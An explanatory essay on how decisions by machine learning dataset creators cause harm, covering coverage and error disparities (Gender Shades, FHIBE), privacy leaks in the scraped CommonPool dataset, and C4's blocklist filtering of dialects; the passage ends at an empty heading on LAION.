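# Dataset creators and the harms of machine learning: how decisions about data cause harm, and who answers for them

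## What a training dataset is, who makes it, and what accountability means

A training dataset is a collection of examples that a computer program uses to build a machine learning model. The examples might be photographs with captions, past job applications with a record of whom the company hired, or billions of web pages. These models now screen job applicants, moderate social media and write prose. When a model harms somebody, the cause sometimes lies in the examples, which people chose. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists have spent the past decade arguing over what those people owe to others.

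In ordinary software, a programmer writes explicit instructions for every part of a task, whereas in machine learning the programmer writes a procedure that adjusts itself to data. Ciston (2025), a field guide for people who work with datasets, describes a model as a very complex formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a model to tell dogs from cats, each example pairs a photograph, which the computer handles as a list of pixel values, with a label, "dog" or "cat". The program runs the photograph through the formula, compares the result with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the result closer to the label. After many rounds, the formula gets most of the photographs right and, if training has gone well, new photographs too. "Learning" is a metaphor for this process. The program has no information about dogs except the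 examples, so if every dog in the collection stands on grass, it can use grass to identify dogs.

Some datasets do not need handwritten labels. A language model trains by predicting the next word in existing text, so the text supplies the right answer. Developers usually start with pretraining, which is broad training on a very large dataset, and then do fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose.

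Developers also need data that the model has not trained on, to tell whether it has learned or only memorised. Ciston compares training data to a student's study guide, validation data to practice tests along the way, and testing data to the final exam. A benchmark is a test dataset that many teams share to compare their models. Khan and Hanna (2022) point out in *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development* that some large datasets serve as benchmarks and others only for training.

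A benchmark doesn't change a model's parameters, but it influences which models people publish, trust and use, so a bad benchmark can cause harm by hiding faults. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on datasets, describes experiments in which researchers trained language models on inputs so incomplete that a person could do little more than guess the answer. The models still scored well because they had picked up accidental patterns in the training data that also appeared in the test data.

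### The steps of making a dataset

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) borrows its account of how datasets are made from software engineering. Before collecting anything, the team sets requirements by working out whether the problem calls for data at all, who will use the dataset, whom those uses will affect, and what properties the data must have. In the design stage, the team decides how to meet the requirements, including whether an existing dataset would do. In the implementation stage, it collects, filters and labels the data, writing instructions for this work and often hiring annotators, who add labels or ratings.

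The team then tests the dataset against its requirements. This should include adversarial testing, in which a tester looks for ways the data could hurt someone, by leaking private details or helping a malicious user. After release, the dataset needs maintenance because errors surface and the data goes out of date. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a team should not create a dataset if it can neither maintain it nor accept the risks of neglecting it. They propose a document for each stage and expect teams to return to earlier stages as circumstances change.

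Practice is often looser. Paullada and colleagues quote a data scientist whose rule was "if it is available to us, we ingest it". Web-scale datasets are too large for anyone to look at every item, so software does most of the sorting. One example is DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with accompanying text. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how it was built.

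CommonPool's curators started from the 2014 to 2022 snapshots of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk. They extracted the addresses of images along with their alt-text, the descriptions that web authors attach to images for accessibility, which they treated as captions. They managed to download 16.8 billion images. They then discarded images and text that software flagged as unsafe, and used a face-detection program to mark faces so that they could be blurred. They also removed images that overlapped with test sets, so that models would not be tested on images they had trained on. The curators released a table of web addresses and captions without the images, so everyone who wants the dataset runs a script that scrapes the web again.

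Somebody could have made each of these choices differently. The dates of the snapshots matter because many site owners began telling crawlers to keep away from their material only in 2023, after the last snapshot. A later audit by Hong and colleagues found that the filters let through a good deal of personal information.

### The people involved

Hong and colleagues extend a scheme by Khan and Hanna, naming eleven roles in three stages. The table follows one photograph through all of them. The nurse, the hospital and the hiring software are invented, but Common Crawl, CommonPool and the hosting platform Hugging Face are real.

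| Stage | Role | What this person or organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Data subject | Is the person whom the data is about | A nurse in a portrait |
| Internet | Data owner | Usually made the item and holds the copyright | The photographer |
| Internet | Data uploader | Puts the item online | The hospital's publicity office |
| Internet | Site host | Runs the website and sets its terms for scraping | The hospital's web company |
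| Dataset | Web archiver | Copies the web in bulk | Common Crawl |
| Dataset | Dataset curator | Selects and formats material for training | The CommonPool team |
| Dataset | Dataset annotator | Adds labels or other information, by hand or with software | The CommonPool team, using a face detector |
| Dataset | Dataset distributor | Hosts the dataset for download | Hugging Face |
| Usage | Dataset user | Downloads the data, often to train a model | A firm that builds hiring software |
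| Usage | Model user | Operates the finished model | A recruiter |
| Usage | Model subject | Is the person about whom the model makes a decision | A job applicant |

One party can hold several roles, as the CommonPool team did, and the nurse may one day apply for a job through software that her portrait helped to train. She may not know about any of this, because the uploader may not have asked her before posting the picture.

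A "dataset creator" is whoever decides what goes into a dataset and how to prepare and release it. This always includes the curator, but it includes annotators and distributors only to the extent that they make such decisions. An hourly worker who follows someone else's labelling instructions makes few. The curator's position is unusual because one team gathers material from a vast number of websites and releases it to a vast number of users. When Hong and colleagues wrote their paper, the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, had more than 2.2 million downloads.

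### Four kinds of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, defines most of the harms at issue. Researchers speak of allocative harm when a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs, housing or loans, from disadvantaged groups. A current example is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells human resources software. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports a plaintiff's allegation that the company's screening tool blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. Workday must face the claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The allegation concerns outcomes, so even if it proves true, the fault could lie in the training data, in the design of the software or in how employers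 used it.

Demeaning representation occurs when a system portrays members of a group as lower in status or less worthy of respect. This harms the group's standing, even if nobody loses a job or a loan. For example, programs that score online comments for toxicity have tended to rate mere mentions of LGBTQ identities as toxic. This tendency can be traced to data, since one team of researchers found that a dataset for training such programs disproportionately linked words for queer identities with the label "toxic".

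People lose privacy when their private information goes where they would not want it, or when someone collects it without their informed consent. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a dataset of some five billion image-text pairs scraped from the web, and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

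These can all be downstream harms, which occur after release, through the dataset's use or through models trained on it. Harm done in making the dataset comes earlier, and no test of the finished model will reveal it. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), the Kenyan annotator Ephantus Kanyugi describes outlining the wounds of dead people in crime-scene photographs for an AI system, zooming in to do so, with no mental health support. Koebler interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia for *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026). Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography, then worked a second job as the human behind sex chatbots, and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress.

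Both men are officers of the same workers' group, the Data Labelers Association, so their testimony shows that such harm happens but gives little evidence of how often. Workers have sued Scale AI, a large labelling company, in the United States over pay and traumatic material. The company told reporters that it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them stop a task at any time and offers mental health resources.

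### Accountability, blame and liability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and what he calls a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday use of the word, which can stand for almost any virtue in an institution.

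Hutchinson and colleagues apply the same sequence to datasets. In the information stage, the creator tells the forum where the material came from, what the filters removed, who labelled the rest and why the team made those choices. In the discussion stage, the forum questions this account and asks for more information. In the consequences stage, a journal might reject the paper, a platform might take the dataset down, or a court might award damages. Consequences can also be positive, such as the forum's approval.

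For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely giving out information because it can lead to consequences. Publishing a thorough description of a dataset is therefore not enough if nobody in particular has the job of reading it or the power to act on it. The person with the medical records got an answer from a dataset creator, but an answer amounts to accountability only if someone could have imposed consequences for a bad one. With datasets, it is hard to find that someone. A minister answers to a particular parliament, but the team behind a scraped dataset answers to whoever happens to ask, perhaps a reviewer or a reporter, and the people in the pictures seldom know there is anything to ask about.

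Blame is a judgment that somebody acted wrongly, and accountability doesn't require it. A team might have to explain why most of its photographs come from Western countries, and its reasons might satisfy everyone. Legal liability is a duty to compensate someone or accept a penalty. Courts are only one of the places where dataset creators can be held accountable, so a creator who has broken no law may still owe an explanation to the people in the data. A company can also settle a lawsuit by paying without explaining anything.

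### The central argument

The argument for holding dataset creators accountable is that their decisions affect people who had no say in them. Creators decide what to include in a dataset, how to sort it and what to throw away, and those decisions shape how a model trained on it behaves. People who make decisions with such effects on others should have to answer for them. Hutchinson and colleagues use the phrase "data as scapegoat" for blaming a harm on "the data", as if no one had made it.

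Datasets clearly reflect the decisions of the people who make them. Paullada and colleagues describe a 2019 attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a famous benchmark of labelled photographs, by following its documented procedure with images from the same period. The copy differed statistically from the original, largely because of how the researchers combined several annotators' judgements into a single label. Changing how much agreement they required among annotators produced very different datasets. How strongly such decisions shape a model's behaviour is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case because the model's design and use also matter. The claim that dataset creators have a duty to answer for their decisions is a moral one, and a reader can accept it and still think that the company deploying a model should answer first.

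In the late 2010s, criticism of datasets came piecemeal. Some researchers found that the main facial analysis datasets contained few darker-skinned faces, others found stereotypes in collections of text, and journalists reported that face datasets included people's personal Flickr photographs without their knowledge. By 2020 this work had grown into a field that Paullada and colleagues could survey, covering topics from representation and labelling to reuse and law. They warned that repairing datasets one at a time would become "a game of dataset whack-a-mole" as long as researchers measured progress mainly by scores on datasets.

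## Who is in the data: coverage and unequal error rates

A dataset's coverage is the range of people and circumstances in it, and the number of examples of each. Some creators plan it, while others use whatever data is easiest to get. Either way, coverage can lead a model to make more mistakes about some people than others.

### How a small group loses out

Training adjusts a model to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. If the examples come from several groups, that average is a weighted sum:

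L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Here L is the average error, p₁ is the first group's share of the data, L₁ is that group's average error, and so on for the other groups. A group that supplies 2% of the examples has 2% of the weight in L. A large rise in that group's error can therefore still leave L lower when the error falls slightly for everyone else.

Suppose a model has one setting, t, that must serve two groups. Group A's error is t², so A does best at t = 0. Group B's error is (t − 1)², so B does best at t = 1. If A supplies 90% of the data and B 10%, the average error is 0.9t² + 0.1(t − 1)². Its slope is 2t − 0.2, so it is lowest at t = 0.1, where A's error is 0.01 and B's is 0.81. With equal shares, the average error is lowest at t = 0.5, where both groups have an error of 0.25.

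Giving the groups equal shares of the data raises A's error from 0.01 to 0.25. If 90% of the model's users belong to A, the average error across users also rises, from 0.09 to 0.25. A developer who looks only at that average will prefer the unequal shares.

A and B conflict because they share one setting. Real models have far more settings, and a model that can tell the groups apart can often treat them differently. It still has to learn the right treatment for each group, and there may be too few examples for that. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simple case in which two groups follow the same pattern from different starting points. An example would be rents in two cities that rise with floor area at the same rate, but from different base prices. Data from both cities help to estimate the rate, but only data from the small city help to estimate its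 base price. The expected squared error for a city is roughly σ²(1 + 1/n), where σ² is the unavoidable noise and n is the number of examples from that city. The error is therefore about 10% above the noise with ten examples and 0.1% above it with a thousand.

If error rates are unequal because the groups share a setting, a developer who knows each example's group can fix the problem by reweighting. Counting each of B's examples nine times gives the same result as equal shares of the data. If the cause is a shortage of examples, reweighting helps much less, because it adds no information and makes the model depend heavily on the quirks of a few cases.

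Rolf and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including photographs of skin lesions grouped by the patient's age and book reviews grouped by genre. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the mix of groups. Across a wide middle range of mixes, the overall error barely changed while the errors for individual groups changed considerably, so a creator can often reduce one group's error without raising the overall error much. Reweighting helped most when one group was almost absent, but a good mix helped more than reweighting did. On two of the datasets reweighting did little, and on the book reviews it raised the error.

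Rolf and colleagues show that when the number of examples limits accuracy and the groups are equally hard to learn, the mix of data with the lowest error across the whole population gives small groups more than their population share. This is because a group's first few hundred examples reduce error more than another few hundred from a group that already has plenty. If the part of the error that depends on a group's own data falls in inverse proportion to its number of examples, a group with 10% of the population should supply 25% of the data. The best mix is harder to find in practice. When Rolf and colleagues estimated it from small pilot samples of reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

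### Gender Shades

A benchmark's overall score weights each group by its share of the examples, so a model can perform poorly on a group with few examples and still score well. Labeled Faces in the Wild, long a standard test for face recognition, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One system's reported accuracy of 97.35% on it was not broken down by race or gender.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, broke averages like that one down by group. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Their benchmark was a set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries where women hold many seats and where skin tones tend towards one end of the range or the other. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on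 a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the lower three types as lighter and the upper three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in this benchmark, compared with 4.4% in one of the existing benchmarks they examined.

| Program | Overall error, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap between best and worst group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
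| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 16.7 points |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the skin tones varied, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

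The study measured the programs' mistakes but could not establish their cause, because the companies had not disclosed their training data. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so skin tone alone cannot explain the mistakes. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be associated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Researchers continued to disagree about how much such gaps in accuracy come from data. In 2020, Gebru and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued publicly about this after a dispute over a program that sharpens blurred faces.

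All three companies released new versions within seven months. When researchers ran the same portraits through them in August 2018, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, whose products the original study had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. IBM and Microsoft attributed their improvements largely to better training data, but neither published enough detail for outsiders to separate the effect of new data from that of other changes. In its own version of the test, IBM counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers found 16.97%.

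### Where the gaps stand now

Most users of facial analysis have little need to tell men from women. Police forces and border agencies want face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, tabulates how error rates vary by age, sex and race.

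Newer products are often better. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that disparities between demographic groups were shrinking in the latest programs that estimate a person's age from their face. But organisations can keep using old software for years, as a case in Britain shows.

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests reports that the search found the right person more than 99% of the time when that person was in the database, but that in "a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to return wrong matches for some demographic groups. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports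 that the rate of mistaken identifications was significantly higher for women, and for Black and Asian people, than for white men.

Wilding and Boffey also found that police forces had successfully lobbied to keep using the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The harm therefore depended on the decision to keep using the system as well as on whatever the algorithm had learned. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. It has bought a replacement from Idemia, and a separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) of tests on that algorithm reports that, at some settings, it is highly accurate with no significant demographic variation.

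Accountability also failed, because Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could not question decisions it had not heard about. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy head calls it disappointing that nobody had told the office about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

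### FHIBE, a dataset built on consent

To look for gaps like these, a developer needs test images with reliable information about the people in them. Most available image datasets were scraped from the web without the subjects' consent. *Introducing FHIBE*, from Sony AI, a research arm of Sony, describes developers who responded by not checking for bias at all. Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) as an alternative to the scraped datasets.

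*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Data companies recruited people online to send in pictures of themselves. Participants signed a consent form that covered public release and the processing of biometric data, and they can withdraw their images at any time without losing their pay. They stated their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so annotators did not have to guess. The companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was twelve times that. Software painted over bystanders and number plates, and staff then checked every image by eye.

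The companies delivered 28,703 images for FHIBE for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost around $450,000 more. Together, these costs come to roughly $73 for each image released, not counting the salaries of the 25 people who worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years. At $10.75 an image, the 12.8 billion images in the scraped dataset CommonPool would cost about $138 billion. FHIBE is for testing models, which takes far fewer images than training them.

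The team discarded 6,868 images for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules, 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and 3,848 because it suspected that the sender was not the person in the picture. Xiang and colleagues think that fair pay may have encouraged such impersonation. The companies offered more money for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to pose as them.

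The team used FHIBE to test existing models on tasks such as finding a face in a picture or deciding whether two pictures show the same person. The models tended to do best on people under 30, people with lighter skin and people with Asian ancestry, and worst on older people, people with darker skin and people with African ancestry. There were many exceptions. One face detector did best on light-skinned women of Asian ancestry, and another on light-skinned women of African ancestry.

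The detailed labels also helped explain some gaps. Face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she", which the team traced to their more varied hairstyles. Models that divide a face into parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey and white beards. Knowing the cause of a gap, a developer can, for example, make a model robust to hairstyles without collecting more pictures of women.

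Xiang and colleagues also tested two older general-purpose models that connect images with language. They asked one, BLIP-2, questions that presupposed something bad about the person in the picture, such as what crime the person had committed. It gave toxic answers more often about people of African or Asian ancestry.

The results depend on the test set. Models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter skin on FACET, another fairness benchmark. The FHIBE team attributed much of the disagreement to differences in pose and in how much of the body was visible. FHIBE's pictures are more uniform than scraped ones, with people usually close to the camera and near the centre. Models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets for many tasks, so FHIBE may understate how often they fail in ordinary use.

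### The case against being included

Some critics doubt that being included in a dataset benefits everyone. If the police use face recognition most heavily on Black people, adding Black faces to the training data makes the tool better at finding the people the police already watch most closely. The 2017 essay *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* opposes such inclusion. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) cites the essay when discussing face datasets as tools for surveilling particular groups. It treats a dataset's purpose as a source of harm separate from its composition, so even a perfectly balanced dataset can cause harm if it serves a bad purpose.

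Buolamwini and Gebru gave some of the evidence for this worry. They reported that police face recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans, and cited an investigation that found African Americans were more likely than others to be searched for in them. Collecting faces can itself be intrusive. After their paper Gender Shades, IBM built a more diverse dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to this use.

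One reply is that the police use these systems anyway, and that the errors fall on the same people. A false match can put an innocent person under investigation. Many uses of image analysis also have nothing to do with the police. Buolamwini and Gebru give the example of programs that detect skin cancer, which nobody can check for equal accuracy unless the data include and record a range of skin types. A benchmark used only for testing can also expose a gap in accuracy without improving anybody's search tool, and campaigners cited Gender Shades when they pressed companies to stop selling face recognition to the police. In June 2020, amid protests over racial justice, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police forces.

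Critics can answer that once a company closes the gap in error rates, campaigners lose one of their best arguments for restricting the technology. The British case gives this some support, since the Home Office commissioned its tests alongside work to increase face searching significantly, and a new national service will use the fairer algorithm.

The disagreement is about what the police would do if the data stayed unbalanced. Adding faces does harm if they would otherwise give up the tool, because it keeps the tool in use, but it spares some innocent people from suspicion if they would use the tool anyway. British police forces fought to keep a system they knew to be biased, which suggests that they would carry on, while San Francisco and several other American cities have banned or restricted the technology. A creator therefore has to ask who will use the dataset and for what, because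 counting faces cannot settle the matter.

### Why creators fall short

Even creators who want broad coverage often fail to get it. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had each made at least one dataset with fairness in mind. The study sorts the obstacles by stage of dataset-making, and then by level, from the individual through the academic discipline, the organisation and the law to society. The interviewees came mostly from North America and Europe, so the study probably misses obstacles that matter elsewhere. Sony funded the work, and several of the researchers also worked on FHIBE.

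Some of the obstacles are practical. One curator found plenty of online images from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from the Middle East and Africa. Another said collecting pictures in some regions might mean handing out smartphones first. A third offered $75 or $100 an hour and still had trouble finding medical experts to label X-rays and other scans.

One dataset can also hold only so many kinds of variety. Balancing it by race makes it harder to balance by geography or time of day as well. In FHIBE, for example, the categories of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone yield 1,234 combinations, and the median combination has only nine images.

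Incentives are another obstacle. Interviewees said that machine learning researchers get credit for models and little for data, and one called data "a second-class citizen". Funders seldom pay to maintain a dataset after its release. Some creators had never seen the published guidance on fair collection, much of which appeared in venues that machine learning researchers do not read. In industry, one interviewee described clients who settled for a good average. They were content with a product that worked for 99% of customers and asked, "why do I need to care about that last 1%?"

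Zhao and colleagues conclude that individual effort will not be enough, and recommend that funders pay for maintenance and that the field adopt norms on pay for data workers. A creator who lacks the money to cover a group has a fair excuse for the gap, but not for failing to disclose it, since stating which groups are scarce takes little effort. Cost also explains much of what creators do instead. One interviewee thought scraping the web might be the most efficient way to build a diverse dataset, and added that doing it ethically was "really hard and really expensive".

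## Web scraping and automatic filtering

Web scraping, the bulk, automatic copying of material from websites, costs almost nothing per item. In 2021 the German nonprofit LAION, which makes open image datasets, told donors that every $5,000 would pay for at least another billion image-text pairs. That is about a two-thousandth of a cent per pair, whereas FHIBE's photographs, taken with consent, cost $10.75 each before any checking. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) quotes LAION's estimate and points out that careful filtering can cost far more than collection.

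Scraping is cheap because nobody looks at the pictures or asks the people in them for consent. Dataset creators choose the sources, tools and cut-off points, and each choice determines what happens to millions of items at once.

### Building CommonPool

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, built CommonPool for a competition in which entrants pick a subset of the pool, train a model on it with a fixed recipe and compare scores on 38 tests. The curators therefore aimed to supply raw material and left most of the selection to the entrants.

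They first decided to take whole Common Crawl snapshots instead of choosing websites. This let in any publicly accessible material the crawl had captured, including leaked documents and pages that their owners later took down.

Next, they extracted about 88 billion pairs of image addresses and alt-text, and used the alt-text as the caption regardless of its content. Many web authors write alt-text to attract search engines. In an earlier dataset built the same way, Birhane and colleagues repeatedly found "mom", "nun" and "sister" in the captions of pornography, and found innocent pictures of schoolgirls captioned with many terms that sexual predators search for. A model trained on such pairs can learn these associations.

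The curators then tried to download about 40 billion of the images but got fewer than half. Their download tool also saves the metadata that cameras attach to photographs. When Hong and colleagues examined 5,000 CommonPool images with location tags, 28.6% of the tags gave precise coordinates, and some of those images also contained a person's full name.

One program removed obscene, sexually explicit or threatening text, and another removed sexually explicit images. Together they discarded about 19% of the pairs, leaving 13.6 billion. Neither checked for passports, bank cards or home addresses, so a scanned passport could pass both filters. For faces, the curators used a free detector, SCRFD, although their own comparison had found Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, more accurate.

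They also removed images that nearly matched those in the tests entrants' models would face, about 3% of the total. Skipping this step makes models look better than they are. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that, for some text-writing tests, nearly a quarter of the answers were already in C4, a text dataset that a Google team made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. CommonPool's curators did not compare the images with one another, so a private photograph that several websites have copied can appear in the pool several times.

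Because the curators released links and not images, a picture that disappears from the web also disappears from later downloads. Its caption and the positions of any faces stay in the released table, though. The blurring happens on the user's computer, and the user can switch it off or use the positions to extract the faces.

Links also reduce the legal risk to the people who publish them. Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators for *The social construction of datasets*, and some said their institutions had forbidden them to publish images and told them to publish links. Google's lawyers let the C4 team release only the instructions for making its dataset.

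### What an audit found in CommonPool

In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, 12.8 million entries, using the curators' own script on its default settings. Software read any text inside the images and flagged possible names, card numbers and other personal details. Many of the flags were false alarms, so the researchers inspected flagged items manually and counted only those they could confirm. They did not check items the software had not flagged, and they searched mainly in English, so the counts are minimums.

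The images found in CommonPool included credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. One social security number was on a military document that a social media account in the same name had posted. CommonPool's copy came from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have kept the document out. Another picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. It probably came from a news story or blog, and the parents may have agreed to its use there.

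To count résumés, the researchers searched the images for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". This gave 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. They discarded anything illegible, fake or not a résumé, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a profile or news story shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. They found matches for 168 of the résumés.

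The sample was a thousandth of the pool, so 168 matches suggest about 168,000 such images in the whole. The 95% confidence interval runs from 136,000 to 200,000, and the paper's headline figure of "at least 136,000" is its lower end. The figure counts images, and some résumés appeared on several sites, so the number of people is smaller. However, the figure leaves out the 637 résumés that looked real but that the researchers could not match to anyone.

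Many people post a résumé because they want strangers to read it, and Hong and colleagues accept that a person's professional history may reasonably be public. But some of these résumés also listed disabilities, criminal records, the birth dates of children or the phone numbers of referees, who had not posted anything. About 80% of the matched images came from three image and document hosts, which suggests that many were copies the job seekers did not control.

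### Why a good detector misses so many faces

A detector's recall is the share of real cases that it finds. In the curators' own test, SCRFD had a recall of 90.53%, which sounds high. The number of faces it misses depends on how many there are to find:

missed = number of images with faces × (1 − recall)

Rekognition found a face in about 19,000 of 100,000 randomly selected CommonPool images. If the same share holds for all 12.8 billion, around 2.4 billion images show a face. A detector with SCRFD's recall would miss about 230 million of them, and Rekognition, with a recall of 93.75%, would miss 150 million. Even a detector that found 99.9% of faces would leave 2.4 million images unblurred, twice as many as ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures.

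Hong and colleagues measured the failures directly. They checked by eye the 1,445 images in which Rekognition had found a face and SCRFD had found none. Real human faces appeared in 854, drawings in 357, and no face at all in 234. Scaling up the 854 gives between 100 and 119 million images in the whole pool. This estimate is expected to be lower than the 230 million in the calculation, because the audit did not count images in which SCRFD had found some faces and missed others, or any face that Rekognition had also missed.

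Most of the missed faces cover fewer than 400 pixels and would be hard to recognise, so the figure of a hundred million unblurred faces overstates how many people are at risk of recognition. Still, the researchers saw many clear portraits, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name, in the picture or its caption. At that rate, nearly seven million images across CommonPool would come with a name, though an estimate from 52 cases is rough.

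The curators could have set the detector to flag more possible faces. That would have blurred more things that are not faces, which already made up about a quarter of SCRFD's detections. But blurring an object by mistake harms nobody, and Gadre and colleagues found that blurring had little effect on how well models performed, so the curators could have accepted more false detections. They did warn users in CommonPool's datasheet that the data very probably contained sensitive material.

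### C4's list of bad words

Filters can also do harm by removing too much. The C4 team discarded every page that contained any word on a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed, a use in which a mistake loses one suggestion rather than a whole page.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without its word blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 21% of the text, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

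To find out whose writing a filter had removed, researchers used software that classifies text by dialect. The software was trained on tweets whose locations had been matched with census data on race.

| Dialect, as judged by the software | Share of pages the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

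Software built to identify dialect in tweets is imprecise on web pages, and it classifies the text rather than its author. But a sevenfold difference is hard to attribute to noise. Mentions of sexual orientation also made a page more likely to be removed. When the researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", most were sexual or offensive, but 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were not, including some about same-sex marriage.

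African American English makes up only 0.07% of C4's pages, and the word list was not the main reason. The removal rate implies that the share was only about 0.1% before the list was applied. The web archive itself, or earlier filters, had already left most of it out. One of those filters dropped any page that software was less than 99% sure was in English, and Dodge and colleagues did not measure its effect. They found that half of a sample of C4's pages came from computers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Some Indian and Nigerian sites use American servers, so the real gap is probably smaller.

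One of C4's creators told Orr and Crawford that the team "just took that list [of obscene words] as is" because changing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the decision about what is bad. But adopting the list put somebody else's beliefs into the dataset, and editing it would at least have required the team to read it. The same creator later called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" as a way of removing some pornography.

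The creator also thought that the filter probably did the model no harm, since most benchmarks don't mention sex. The filter may not have lowered benchmark scores, but Dodge and colleagues predict a harm that those benchmarks would not measure. They expect translation and search tools to work worse on text by and about the people whose pages the filter removed, though they did not train models to test this. They recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

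Some later projects filtered pages by their web address instead of the words on them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocks 4.6 million web domains and scores each address for suspicious words. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes one that drops pages on the "UT1 adult list". *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains that this list comes from a collection that schools use to control internet access. People and programs add to it, and one man, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week.

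A health page that uses the word "sex" is now more likely to stay in the dataset. But the UT1 list also covers sites where users can post adult material, including several social networks, so a filter that uses it may remove a lot of ordinary conversation. The definition of adult content also still comes from someone who had classrooms in mind.

### LAION-400M and LAION-5B

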